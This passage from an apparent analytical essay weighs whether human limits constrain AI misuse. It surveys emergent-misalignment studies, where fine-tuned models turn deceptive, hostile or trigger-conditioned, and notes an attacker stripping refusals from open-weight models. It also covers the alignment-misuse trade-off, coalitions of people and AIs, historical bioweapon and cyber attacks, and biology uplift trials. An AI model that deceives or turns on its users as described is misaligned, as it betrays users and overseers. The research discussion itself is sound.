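Another reply is that many cheap attempts can replace one reliable agent. Suppose a project takes 500 decisions, and the agent has a 1% chance of ruining it at each one, whether by refusing, drifting from the goal or making a mistake. The chance of finishing is 0.99^500, or about 0.66%. If the attacker runs 100 independent copies, the chance that at least one finishes is 1 − 0.9934^100, or about 48%.

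Real copies would not be independent. If training makes one refuse at decision 300, the others may well refuse there too. Each failure also gives defenders a chance to notice the attack. Repetition suits attacks over the internet, where an attacker has many separate targets and loses little when an attempt fails. It is much less suited to attacks that use up scarce materials.

The strongest objection to the argument is that an attacker can download an open-weight model that a company has already trained to follow instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* adds that people often have to run such models on their own machines, which takes hardware and technical ability. That might stop a disturbed individual, but probably not an organized group. The attacker would then have to train away the model's refusals while keeping its obedience, which sounds much easier than aligning an AI from scratch.

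### Models trained on harmful data

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that this may be harder than it sounds. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the original experiment, which several of them published in 2025. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the answers always contained insecure code. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the experiment was published had not expected this. The paper also reproduced the effect in three families of models, including some with only half a billion parameters.

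An attacker who trains a model to do one kind of harm might therefore get a model that harms him as well. But the main experiment taught the model to betray the person it was working for, whereas an attacker would want to teach it to help him hurt somebody else. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The attacker's data would be closer to the teaching version in that the model does what its user wants, though the teaching requests were harmless and his would not be.

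Dubiński and colleagues later found that the teaching version could also cause misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on it seemed fine on the usual test questions but gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from the training, such as a statement that the task was educational. They call this conditional misalignment, and it also appeared in models after several attempts to prevent or repair the original effect.

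In one test, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. This rose to 22.3% when they told it to format its answers as Python code. In another test, they trained a model on recipes, and the fish recipes contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

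An attacker could easily miss misalignment in his retrained model. The model might obey the few ordinary requests he tests it on, then misbehave during the attack because the attack resembles the training. AI companies have the same problem, but many more people to look for it.

Hostility is also different from a lack of refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong effect. The models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but their answers to harmful questions stayed much the same. This is close to the worst combination for an attacker. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) found that removing a model's refusals on one subject can also weaken them on unrelated subjects, which would suit an attacker better. They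 call this emergent misalignment too, but a model that refuses less hasn't necessarily become hostile to its user.

How much a model changes depends heavily on which model it is. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, on subjects outside the training. They measured each change as

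Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of the behaviour before the training and r′ the rate after it. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always behaves badly. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the models ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The lowest score may partly reflect the training method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

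Deception increased in all eight models, though only by 0.005 in Qwen3.8-27B. All eight also gave coherent answers less often, by as much as 26.5 percentage points. An agent that lies more and makes less sense is poorly suited to a long project without supervision. But the attacker can choose his model, and the range of scores suggests some would suit him much better than others.

The measurements are unreliable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored one set of answers and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI model judged them and how borderline scores were treated. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular tastes in art and the like produced misaligned answers 5.88% of the time, and training on toilet-themed answers did so 4.52% of the time. Some of what looks like acquired malice may therefore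 just be damage that any strange training causes.

Even a more careful attacker might not be able to avoid the side effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice under various learning schedules, but found none that taught the bad advice without the wider misbehaviour. They also cite earlier work in which models reached general misalignment more easily than the narrow kind.

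Repairing the model afterwards is no more reliable. When Rao and colleagues alternated between bad and good financial advice, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment even after 10,000 examples of good behaviour.

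These experiments support the argument somewhat by showing that crude retraining can make a model a poor delegate. But they stop short of testing loyalty. The researchers mostly asked short questions, and nobody gave a retrained agent a long task for a malicious user and checked whether it was still serving that user at the end. The results also don't apply to an attacker who tricks a model without retraining it, or to an insider who has a version that was never trained to refuse.

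### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

If attackers need aligned AI, alignment research could help them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine several techniques with this in mind.

| Technique | What it does | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Changes a model's internal activity directly, for instance to make it more honest | Raises the risk, because the same method can make a model dishonest or more responsive to a malicious user |
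| Learning from feedback | Trains a model towards answers that people, or another AI, prefer | Raises the risk by making the model more helpful to everyone. Training it to be harmless works against this, but further training can undo that part |
| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction from outside | Raises the risk, because whoever gains control can redirect the system |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | No direct route to greater risk, and tricks may stop working |

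Any attacker who can use a model can try to trick it, but changing its internal activity requires the weights, which outsiders have only if the developer publishes them or someone steals them. Making a model robust to these techniques would also make a badly chosen goal harder to change.

*The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, suggests that the better developers align a model, the easier they may make it for an adversary to misalign it, because a model has to represent bad behaviour to avoid it.

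The philosopher Inchul Yum concluded in 2024 that progress on alignment would probably make the world less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, accepts that there may be a trade-off but does not accept that conclusion. He argues that the right comparison is with a world in which AI advances at its normal rate without the alignment work. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, would occur in that world too. Yum also leaves out a misalignment catastrophe, the main thing alignment work is supposed to prevent.

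Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment work raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 3% to 6% and lowers the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 10% to 4%. Ignoring the small overlap, the total risk falls from 13% to 10%. If the chance of a misalignment catastrophe fell only to 8%, the total would rise to 14%. Kirk-Giannini argues that Yum needs an argument about the sizes of these changes and hasn't given one. Nielsen would add a drawback that the example leaves out, because he thinks much alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

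The trade-off undermines the claim that only misalignment risk grows without limit as AI improves. Misalignment becomes the larger danger if capability improves faster than alignment, but misuse becomes the larger danger if developers learn to make very capable agents do whatever their users want.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a different asymmetry, which doesn't depend on human bottlenecks. They argue that society can influence misuse through people's motives, their access to AI and how closely they are monitored, but could do little if a sufficiently powerful AI suddenly tried to take over. They add that a gradual loss of control would leave more room to respond, and that some measures should reduce both risks, including compulsory risk assessments before release and less racing between developers.

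### Coalitions of people and AIs

An attacker with a disloyal agent doesn't fit neatly under either misuse or misalignment. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) gives a peaceful example of the same difficulty. A businessman, Bob, suspects that AI systems will control everything in a few hundred years, but he buys one to plan his company's strategy anyway because his business will do well in the meantime. The AIs eventually spend all the world's resources on keeping companies like his nominally successful. This outcome required Bob to put his own business ahead of the future and the AI to have goals that nobody else wanted.

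In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes replacing the distinction between misuse and misalignment with the concept of "misaligned coalitions," groups of people and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. Either the people or the AIs may be in charge, and it may be unclear which.

Ngo points out that many of the technical defences against misuse and misalignment overlap. Monitoring AIs for bad behaviour requires many of the same tools as monitoring users. Detecting an AI that will eventually stop pretending to behave well is similar to detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change what a model does.

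Ngo thinks the size of a coalition matters more than who leads it. Open-weight models look dangerous if the worry is terrorists with biological weapons, but they might help defend against states, which have built most of the worst such weapons, because states will have capable AI anyway. Likewise, a misaligned AI on one rented server is a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major army.

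On this view, the argument from human limits becomes a question about how much human work a coalition needs and whether it can get it. A terrorist with an obedient AI and an AI with a few deceived helpers might both need a laboratory technician, and a shortage of technicians would hold both back. Ngo counts terrorist groups as misaligned coalitions, but his definition fits some attackers badly. A person who only wants to kill as many people as possible isn't trying to seize power, and he is one of the attackers for whom a disloyal agent might be good enough.

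## What stopped human attackers before AI

Records of attempted mass killings from before AI could help show which limits held the attackers back. The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that pursued biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in the 1990s. It had the motive, money and followers that most would-be mass murderers lack. Its nerve gas killed 22 people, but its biological weapons apparently never harmed anyone.

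### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara started Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 4,000 members by 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. It raised money through donations, yoga classes and health food businesses, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, and later that only they would survive it. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. That defeat seems to have persuaded him to bring about the apocalypse himself.

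Some of the cult's ideas were science fiction, such as giant mirrors in space and a machine for causing earthquakes. The cult also bought land in Australia to look for uranium. The biological programme was more serious. Its head had done doctoral studies in virology, another senior member was a medical doctor, and the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

The cult concentrated on anthrax and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. In 1990 members drove trucks around Tokyo and two American naval bases, spraying large amounts of what they took to be the toxin. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. The cult had already tested the liquid on mice, with no effect, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. Three years later, members released what they hoped was anthrax from a rooftop in a residential neighbourhood.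 Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with one, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it and to spread it without infecting its own members. Several steps were going badly, so help with only one might not have changed the outcome.

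The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto. The attack killed eight people and injured 140, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency. The subway attack of March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, and a 14th victim died in 2020. Counting its other murders, Aum killed 27 people.

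Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the main study of the cult's weapons, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). His team interviewed senior members, some of them on death row. Danzig, quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), attributes the difference between the biological and chemical programmes to the kind of skill each needed. A biologist needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's lead biologist had worked on viruses and knew little about bacteria. The chemists could also buy what they needed on the open market.

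Having 10,000 members helped the group less than one might expect, because about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what they were for. This division of work kept the plans secret, but it meant the same few leaders had to run the programmes, drive the trucks and report to Asahara. They exaggerated their progress to please him.

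The police were "remarkably lax", in the study's words, but they still did a lot of damage to the programme. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It didn't resume its biological work until 1992.

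Researchers disagree about how much the difficulty of the work explains the failure of the cult's biological program. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) treats the failure as a sign that such weapons may be much harder to make than many people claim. Bleek gives about equal weight to the difficulty and the cult's bungling. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's nuclear and chemical projects, blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leader. If the problem was a lack of skill, an AI adviser might have helped. But the cult sprayed a liquid that its own tests on mice had shown to be harmless, and leaders who ignore such a result may well ignore good advice too.

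Asahara's own explanation was that the American government had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Even so, the cult returned to biology after each failure. Danzig found this persistence striking and compares the threat from such cults to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

### The case for tacit knowledge

The idea that practical skill is the main obstacle owes much to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so success depends on specialized knowledge, much of it tacit and learned by working with other scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concludes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a programme can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail. In a later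 book of the same title, she argues that biological weapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely meet expectations, however much a government invests. Organization also matters, because a secret programme has to limit the contacts through which its scientists would learn.

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the programme's start to 1928 and its massive expansion to the end of 1971, when the country was negotiating a treaty to ban such weapons. After the expansion, much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put its staff at about 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers, and the whole programme's staff at about 70,000 (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology).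 The Federation of American Scientists puts the programme's total at 25,000 to 32,000. Russia keeps the archives closed, so outsiders can't settle the difference.

By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, and it could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. But the stockpiles still held only unmodified strains, even though its scientists had spent almost two decades trying to improve the organisms through genetics. The weapons also could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

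This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim about disappointing results, but it is weaker evidence of what a terrorist would need. The Soviet military wanted weapons for a major war, in enormous quantities and with properties that no natural strain had. Someone who wanted to kill a few thousand people would not need most of that. The unmodified weapons also passed their tests, so a government with enough time and staff could evidently acquire the skill.

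When the Soviet economy collapsed, many of these experts lost their pay, and Western governments feared they would sell their knowledge. One former laboratory director wrote that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992 and apparently heard nothing back. Russian scientists said that at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran. But the mass departure that officials had predicted did not happen, partly because few people wanted to leave their families and live abroad. Leitenberg concludes that the programme led to virtually no proliferation. Thousands of people had the skill, but it hardly spread because they had to emigrate to pass it on, which would not be necessary if AI could teach it.

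### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Justice Department and FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone (*Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*). Investigators traced the anthrax to a batch that Ivins had made and maintained, according to the summary quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal (2010). He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

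If the authorities were right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, one man with training, a laboratory and the organism killed people with anthrax, which Aum had failed to do with thousands of members. Ivins would also be an exception to Amodei's suggestion that people able to make such weapons have too much to lose to use them. There seem to be very few exceptions. The five deaths don't show how many people the attacker could have killed, because nobody knows whether he was trying to kill more.

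### Objections to the tacit-knowledge thesis

Critics of the thesis point to advances in biotechnology. The Dutch research institute HCSS (2017) stresses that dangerous microorganisms are easy to obtain and that the technology might attract terrorists. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, calls this reasoning the "standard narrative" and admits he has presented it countless times in lectures. In 2008 it led an American commission to predict an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by 2013. No such biological attack came. This suggests that easier laboratory work had not yet led to attacks, though one failed forecast doesn't refute the narrative.

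The absence of attacks may also have other causes. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) accepts that biological weapons are difficult, but lists the taboo against them and the existence of nuclear weapons as further reasons why states have hardly used them since the Second World War. If the taboo prevented many attacks, their absence is weaker evidence that attackers lacked skill, although a taboo among governments would not have restrained Asahara.

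Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't expect AI to change this. George Mason University (2024), introducing a podcast with her, explains that new tools create new problems, which take new expertise to solve. That is often true when a laboratory buys a new machine, but it is less clear for an AI that can also help with the problems it creates. Whether AI can convey practical skill is now a question for experiments.

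### How many people try

Nobody has counted the people who want to kill on a large scale, and researchers can count only those who tried to use certain weapons and came to public notice. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a database of ideologically motivated events since 1990 involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events by mid-2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of the 284 used a biological agent, and every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin instead of a living organism. The 284 attacks killed at least 546 people, about 16 a year.

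Most of the people involved had little relevant skill. Binder says sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and confined to crimes involving insiders, which fits the anthrax letters. But killing a smaller number of people takes no special training. A second START database, which includes ordinary criminals, covers 541 individuals since 1932. Twelve of them each carried out a plot that killed five or more people, and together these plots killed 203. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

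These figures are a poor guide to how many people want mass casualties. The first database leaves out mass murderers who chose guns or bombs, and the second includes poisoners who targeted one person. Attackers also change weapons. Of the 32 plots known to have been abandoned, 12 led to a later plot with conventional weapons. START uses only public sources and has no education data for 393 of the 541 individuals. More than a third of the 541 operated in the United States, probably because American courts publish more than most. All but two of the events Chinese authorities have reported since 1990 come from a single year.

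Another problem is that there have been few serious attempts. None of the 28 biological attacks killed thousands of people. If each had the same independent chance p of doing so, the probability of 28 failures would be (1 − p)^28, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 10%. The record is therefore compatible with a success rate of about one in ten, which would be alarming if many more people tried.

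The 28 attacks weren't independent either, because Aum carried out several of them. Most attackers had far fewer resources than Aum. Bleek knew of only two efforts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the letters. By the same standard, two failures are compatible with a success rate as high as nearly 78%, and the sender of the letters may not have been trying to kill thousands. ICT's *Chemical Biological Radiological Nuclear terrorism* reports that David Franz, a former commander of the US Army's infectious disease institute, judged that a mass-casualty attack would take either a state sponsor or a fairly large, well-funded and very competent terrorist group. Aum was large and well funded but not competent, so its failure doesn't test his claim.

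### NotPetya

Anthrax and sarin don't pass from person to person, so the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters and the cult Aum Shinrikyo had to deliver the weapon to each group of victims. In Aum's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, five members each had to board a train. A computer program that copies itself can spread without the attacker delivering it to each group.

In June 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread between computers. It targeted Ukraine but did damage around the world. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, and ports closed in several parts of the world, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Three years later, an American grand jury charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Willkie's *DOJ indicts six Russian hackers accused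 of unleashing NotPetya malware* (2020) adds that they allegedly had co-conspirators, so the full size of the team is unknown, though it was surely tiny compared with Biopreparat.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Washington Free Beacon's *White House* article gives more than $1.2 billion in losses to companies. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* reports more than $1 billion for American organizations and up to $10 billion worldwide. The security firm ESET said 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If that share applied to a total of $1.2 billion, the rest of the world would have lost $240 million, which is less than Maersk alone lost. So either the true total was much higher or ESET was counting something other than money, such as infected computers.

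NotPetya shows that limits on attention and physical reach don't always limit harm. After its release, each new victim took no extra time from the attackers, so the earlier example of a hacker who needs 200 hours for every intrusion doesn't apply. Skill and numbers still mattered, since the program came from trained officers backed by a government.

The harm was also far from catastrophic by the definitions used here. Even $10 billion was about one eight-thousandth of the world's economic output that year, well below Bostrom's threshold. The attackers also gave up control of the program to make it spread so widely. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", as Sobczak reported in *White House pins ‘reckless’ cyberattack on Russia* (2018).

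### Where the limits held

| Case | What the attackers had | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Aum's biological weapons | Motive, money and followers | Skill, made worse by bad leadership |
| Aum's sarin | The same, with enough skill in chemistry | Physical reach, and disruption by the police |
| Soviet programme | Skill, materials and tens of thousands of staff | No shortage of people or skill; its use depended on a government's decision |
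| Anthrax letters | Skill, a laboratory and the organism | Numbers, since few people with such access want to attack |
| NotPetya | Skill and a government's support | Neither attention nor physical reach once the program was spreading |

A lack of skill best explains the biological failures, but it is also the limit that AI advice is most likely to loosen. We can't tell from Aum's record how much difference such advice would have made. A competent adviser might have told the cult early on that its strains were harmless. The cult could then have obtained better strains, failed at the next step, or given up on biology and put more effort into sarin.

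The historical record also leaves out people who considered making a biological weapon and decided it was too difficult. They may have been better judges of their own abilities than Asahara was. If AI made the work easier, some of them might try, and they could be much more likely to succeed than the people who tried before.

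## Trials of how much AI helps unskilled people with biology

Uplift trials test how much AI helps unskilled people with biology, a question similar to whether an AI adviser would have helped Aum Shinrikyo grow bacteria in the 1990s. In these trials, AI has made unskilled people much better at answering technical questions about biology, and in more recent ones it has also improved their plans for laboratory work. But in the largest trial in a real laboratory, which used models from mid-2025, people with AI were no more likely to finish the work than those without it.

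### Planning on paper

The first trials tested only planning. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with only web search and others with web search and an AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, lists the result as no significant difference (p = 0.64). If AI had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one RAND found would still occur about 64% of the time. OpenAI's early-warning study, also from 2024, found only small gains, which could have been due to chance.

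Several trials since then have found larger effects. Most come from AI companies testing their own models, and CSIS cites one from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Trial | Who took part | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, not significant |
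| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | 30 experts | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models, 2025 | Small groups | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Non-experts | 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Average score of 0.64, against 0.37 |

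Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the result for Opus 4 was one reason Anthropic released that model under stricter protections. That result also fits Amodei's estimate of a doubling or tripling by mid-2025.

The British figure, which looks the most dramatic, is a ratio of odds, so reading it as a ratio of people exaggerates the change. If 10 in 100 novices could write a feasible protocol without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34 in 100 could with it, which is 3.4 times as many people.

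The graders in the Mythos Preview trial did not judge even the best plans fully viable, so a plan can improve a lot and still be inadequate. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar impression of novices. In a trial from late 2026, the AI company asked 20 novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus, half of them using its own model, Beam, and half using an existing one, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain, and 17 of the 20 novices scored zero. Both groups had an AI, so the trial can't show how much either model helps beyond what the internet offers. But it does show that a recent model doesn't automatically turn a novice into a competent planner.

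### Expert-level questions

The standard test of practical knowledge in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Its questions cover problems that virologists run into in the laboratory. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on questions from their own specialties.

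A model that can answer a question may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices by recruiting 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They gave them eight sets of tasks, all on a computer. Ten participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

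Novices' adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, about three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is also a ratio of odds. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so there is little doubt that the AI helped. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

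Novices did no better with AI on one long virology task, scoring 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that finding it would have been the hard part. If so, AI helped on other tasks partly by being a better search engine. The result is also harder to interpret because of refusals by the models and an instruction that the researchers accidentally left out.

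The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2%, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. The novices presumably overruled correct answers or asked questions that led to wrong ones. This weakens the argument that human limits cap misuse, because an attacker could get more out of the AI by interfering less. That only works for tasks the AI can do by itself, which so far exclude most laboratory bench work.

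### At the bench

Laboratory trials are rare because they are expensive and someone has to keep the volunteers safe. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with eight people and found no evidence that AI helped. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task, which took three days, was to get harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

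That difference could easily be due to chance. If four of the ten people were going to succeed with or without AI, a random split would put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the other group, but one success on the first attempt and one more on the second add up to two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which may have hidden some of AI's effect.

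*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative trial so far, run by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Seventy-six could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

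The trial had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

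Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, or 5.2%, compared with five of the 76 without it, or 6.6%. These are too few successes to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%. Given the 6.6% success rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

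The results for individual tasks are more informative. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The gap was wider among people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

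More than half of the novices without AI learned enough from the internet to succeed at cell culture, even though the task needs sterile technique and an eye for whether cells look healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement instead of describing it.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

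One could read the Active Site trial as proof that tacit knowledge is the obstacle. In the DNA assembly task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and Hong and colleagues judged that 56 of them asked for the right ones. Only 12 produced the right result, so the other 44 apparently knew what to use but failed at the lab work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans that SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026, shows that this is mostly wrong. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones. According to the laboratory notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more had the right pieces but used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was about 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original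 count.

Choosing the pieces is a problem a computer can solve, but the AI models often solved it badly. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, there would have been about 25 successes, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the physical work. Participants would also still have had to pass the other core tasks.

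According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 2025 models also handled badly written questions much worse, and novices are likely to write such questions. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore well find more uplift. The reanalysis can't show how much more, because it assessed the quality of the advice and did not test the newer models in the laboratory.

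### Why knowing, planning and doing come apart

The expert who writes a test question has already done part of the solver's work by noticing the problem, picking out the details that matter and describing them in technical language. Often the correct answer is also on a list of options. A novice in a lab who sees cloudy liquid has to decide whether it is a problem at all.

A plan needs many right answers that fit together. One wrong choice early on can make the rest useless, even if every later step is correct. A grader can check whether a plan contains the necessary elements, but may not be able to tell whether it would work in a particular laboratory with the equipment there. When Romero-Severson and colleagues first tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, it repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

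Someone then has to carry out the plan. Suppose a project has 20 steps, the advice at each step is right 95% of the time, and the person follows it correctly 90% of the time. The chance of getting through all 20 is (0.95 × 0.90)^20, or about 4%. Perfect advice raises that only to 0.90^20, or about 12%, so a model can get much better at answering questions without changing the final result much.

But the same person with perfect advice would finish about 82% of the time if he could try each step twice and always tell when the first try had failed. So time, spare materials and the ability to recognize failure matter a lot. An AI could help him recognize failure, for instance by looking at photographs of the cells, but 40% of the AI group in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image.

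Deciding what to do after a failure is a further skill, and newer models are still uneven at it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which follow what the laboratory actually decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. Unlike a trained biologist, a novice usually couldn't supply such a hint.

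Even tests with realistic material don't include hands-on lab work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test with raw data from 100 routine tasks, because the tidy figures in scientific papers may not show how ambiguous real experiments are. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) checks plans for DNA work in a simulator, which can't reproduce every variation in materials, handling and growth.

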